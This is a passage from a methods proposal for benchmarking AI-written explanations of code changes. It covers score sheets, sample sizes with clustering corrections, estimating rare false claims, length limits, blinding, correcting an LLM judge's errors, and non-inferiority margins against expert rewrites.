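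A second expert rewrites the explanations for 55 of the changes, one from each project. The difference between the two experts' scores shows how large a gap between a model and an expert must be to be meaningful.

### The sheet for one change

Each change has a score sheet. For the invoice change, the evidence is the diff and the issue about large invoices. The developer never replied, so there is no recorded reason for removing the retry, and no writer loses credit for not giving one. The figures in the last two rows are invented because real ones would come from people.

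| Measure | Original | Expert rewrite | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Unsettled claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Significant changes mentioned | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gives the recorded reason | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unsupported reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Words | 3 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
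| Judges who preferred it to the original | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reviewers who noticed the missing retry | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The reader task in the last row takes far more time than the rest, so it covers only a subset of the changes. It compares one model's descriptions, the two human ones and no description.

Combining the measures into one score can make the ranking depend on the chosen weights, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell. Suppose a benchmark averaged the share of supported claims, the share of changes mentioned and the share of votes, and gave the original half the votes against itself. The original, "fix invoice timeout", and message C would both score 0.67, although the original is short and true and message C includes an invented reason that the judges liked. Doubling the weight on supported claims would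 put the original ahead, 0.75 to 0.63, and doubling the weight on votes would reverse those two scores.

A total score can hide a trade-off even when every description is true. In the study by Aguiar and colleagues, OMG scored higher than developers overall but lower on conciseness, which might matter more to a team that mostly scans long lists of commits.

A team that has to pick one generator can apply the measures in sequence. It could first reject any generator that makes too many false claims, then choose among the rest using the measure that best fits how it will use the explanations.

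### How many changes?

The blind preference vote sets the size of the sample. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives the number of comparisons needed to tell a true share p₁ from a reference share p₀:

N = ((1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance test and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people have no preference, each description wins 50% of the time. To detect a 60% preference:

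N = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194

NIST also describes a correction that raises this to 204. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 780 comparisons. The study by Aguiar and colleagues used 20 comparisons for each pair of sources, which is enough to reliably detect only a preference of about 80% or more.

Choosing 60% is a judgment about how large a difference matters. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. They also warn against planning for effects found in earlier small studies, because those that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. A team might reasonably ignore a generator that wins 52% of votes, but one that wins 60% seems worth acting on.

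The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Changes from one project are not, because the same few people wrote the original messages and followed the same habits. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of changes per project. The ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, measures how much more alike two changes from the same project are than two from different projects, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). With five changes per project and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 194 to 272. The proposal therefore has 55 projects.

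| Changes per project | Changes needed | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 272 | 55 |
| 10 | 369 | 37 |
| 20 | 563 | 29 |

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, but nobody seems to have published one for preferences between commit messages. At 0.20, the design needs about 350 changes. A pilot with ten projects would give a rough estimate, and the final analysis should use the correlation in the real data. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one that ignored the correlation.

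Three judges vote on each pair, and their majority vote counts as one result. Aguiar and colleagues recorded 85 seconds per match, and at that rate one full comparison takes about 20 hours of judging.

Three models and two human baselines give six comparisons, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher hold up only after adjusting for the number of tests and for the models having answered the same questions. The simplest adjustment for the number of tests divides the 5% significance level by six, which raises the required sample to about 300 independent changes, or 420 with five per project. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies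 Holm's procedure, a version that misses fewer real differences, to every pair, so that a researcher can't count only the tests that look good. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the other five as exploratory needs a smaller sample, and the figure of 275 changes assumes this approach.

For claim precision and coverage, the analysis should average the differences between two writers on each change. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and vary equally, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the figures in it give a half.)

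### Rare errors

The rate of false descriptions is harder to measure than preferences because a good generator produces few of them. Suppose people check 200 of a model's descriptions and find four with a false claim. The estimate is 2%, but the Wilson method, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* recommends for almost any sample size, gives a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5.0%. Even if the checkers found no false descriptions, the interval would extend to 1.9%.

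Telling apart a model that is wrong 2% of the time and one that is wrong 4% of the time takes about 1,140 descriptions from each. Clustering increases that number by an uncertain amount. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that design effects can be unreliable for rare outcomes and suggests simulating the study instead.

A cheaper route is to have a model judge screen every description and have people read only the ones it flags. Errors planted in true descriptions show how many the judge misses, which allows a correction:

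estimated false descriptions = confirmed flags / share of planted errors caught

Suppose the judge flags 40 of one model's 550 unlimited descriptions, people confirm that 11 are false, and the judge catches 80% of the planted errors. The estimate is 11 / 0.8, or about 14 false descriptions, which is 2.5% of the 550. With 100 planted errors, the 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, so this estimate is likely too low. People should therefore also read 100 descriptions that the judge passed. If the judge catches 80% of errors, about three false descriptions remain among the 510 it passed, and a sample of 100 will usually contain none or one. Finding four would mean the judge catches far fewer than 80%.

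### Controlling length and hiding style

The length-limited descriptions show how much of a model's success comes from writing more. If a model beats the expert's rewrite in 65% of votes without a limit but in only 50% with one, the extra length accounts for the difference. The extra words added information if the unlimited descriptions also mention more significant changes and more recorded reasons, but if only the word count rose, the judges were probably rewarding padding.

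A word limit based on the expert's rewrite is fairer than one based on the original message, because three words would leave no room to mention the retry. But a limit does not stop a model from inventing reasons. Message C does so in 16 words, within the 18-word limit set by the expert's rewrite.

Hiding the source of a description does little if judges can recognize it by its style. Ren and colleagues removed the names and settings from 17 descriptions of each change, but language models wrote 16 of them, which could easily make the developer's stand out. The proposed design shows judges only two descriptions at a time, in the same layout. A script removes headings, bullet points, emoji, type labels such as "fix:" and tool signatures, and replaces each issue number with a neutral link that judges can open. It changes no other words. Having a model rewrite every description in one style would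 hide the source better, but it could add or remove errors.

After the voting, each judge guesses which description in each pair a person wrote. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. The designer can then compare the votes of judges who guessed right with those of judges who guessed wrong, although a judge may have guessed that a model wrote a description because it was the better one.

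### Auditing the model judge

The judge also scores coverage and reasons. Faults in these are common enough that people can check a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used this arrangement, with a language model scoring every message in their benchmark and six people rating a subset, three people to each message. They rounded the average human rating to a whole number before comparing it with the model's, which hides differences of less than half a point.

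A judge's raw pass rate is usually wrong, because it fails some sound descriptions and passes some faulty ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

corrected pass rate = (raw pass rate + catch rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + catch rate − 1)

The catch rate is the share of faulty descriptions that the judge rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of sound ones that it accepts. Both are calculated from descriptions that people have also scored.

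Correcting one writer's score with the judge's error rates on another writer's descriptions can make a comparison worse. Suppose 10% of the developers' descriptions and 10% of a model's are faulty. The judge passes 95% of sound descriptions by either, but it catches 80% of the developers' faults and only 40% of the model's, because the model's are more fluent. The raw pass rates are 87.5% for the developers and 91.5% for the model, a gap of 4 points even though the two are equally good. Correcting both with the developers' rates gives 90% and 95.3%, which widens the gap to 5.3 points.

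Judges' errors can reverse the ranking of two models, as Fiedler (2026) showed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

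Fiedler got the direction right with a different correction, which uses human scores for each model separately:

corrected score = human average on the audited sample + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the audited sample)

The weight λ is close to 0 for a poor judge, so the human scores dominate. Even this method overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favorable answer.

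In the proposed design, people therefore score 100 descriptions from each of the five writers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to be that large to give a precise quality estimate for each writer. *CodeReviewBench* checked 150 comments from 11 tools, about 14 per tool. The human and automated scores ranked the tools fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.69), but the researchers note that so few comments can't give a precise quality estimate for any one tool.

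### Matching each claim to its evidence

A designer who has filled in all the sheets still has to decide what they support. Each claim depends on a particular baseline:

| Claim about a generator | Baseline | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| "More informative than typical messages" | Original messages, without filtering for quality | Coverage and recorded reasons, with claim precision to rule out invention |
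| "Preferred to typical messages" | Original messages | Blind votes, with and without the length limit |
| "As accurate as a careful author" | Expert rewrites | Share of descriptions with a false claim, claim precision and coverage |
| "Explains changes as well as their authors do" | The authors' own answers | Supported reasons, including those that no record contains |
| "Helps reviewers" | No description, and the original message | Faults found in the reader task |

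The third claim is the easiest to get wrong because it is about equality. If a test finds no significant difference between a model and the experts, the model may be as accurate, or the sample may be too small to detect a difference. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains how medical researchers handle this. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest disadvantage they would accept in the new treatment. They call the treatment "non-inferior" only if the confidence interval rules out a disadvantage as large as the margin.

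If the model and the experts each make a false claim in 2% of descriptions, the 275 changes give an 80% chance of showing that the model's rate is less than about 4 points above the experts'. Many teams would want a stricter margin. A margin of 2 points takes about 770 independent changes, or 1,080 with five per project, and an expert has to describe every one.

Careless work also makes this claim easier to support, whereas it usually makes a difference harder to find. Checkers who miss errors by both writers will rate them equally accurate. The planted errors guard against this, because a tie isn't credible if the checkers missed most of them. The experts' rewrites also have to be good, since matching a hurried one proves little.

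Axelsson describes a further risk that arises when each new treatment is compared with the last one to pass. If the benchmark allows one model to be 2 points worse than the experts, and its successor to be 2 points worse than that model, the successor could pass while being 4 points worse than the experts. The benchmark should therefore compare each new model directly with the expert rewrites.
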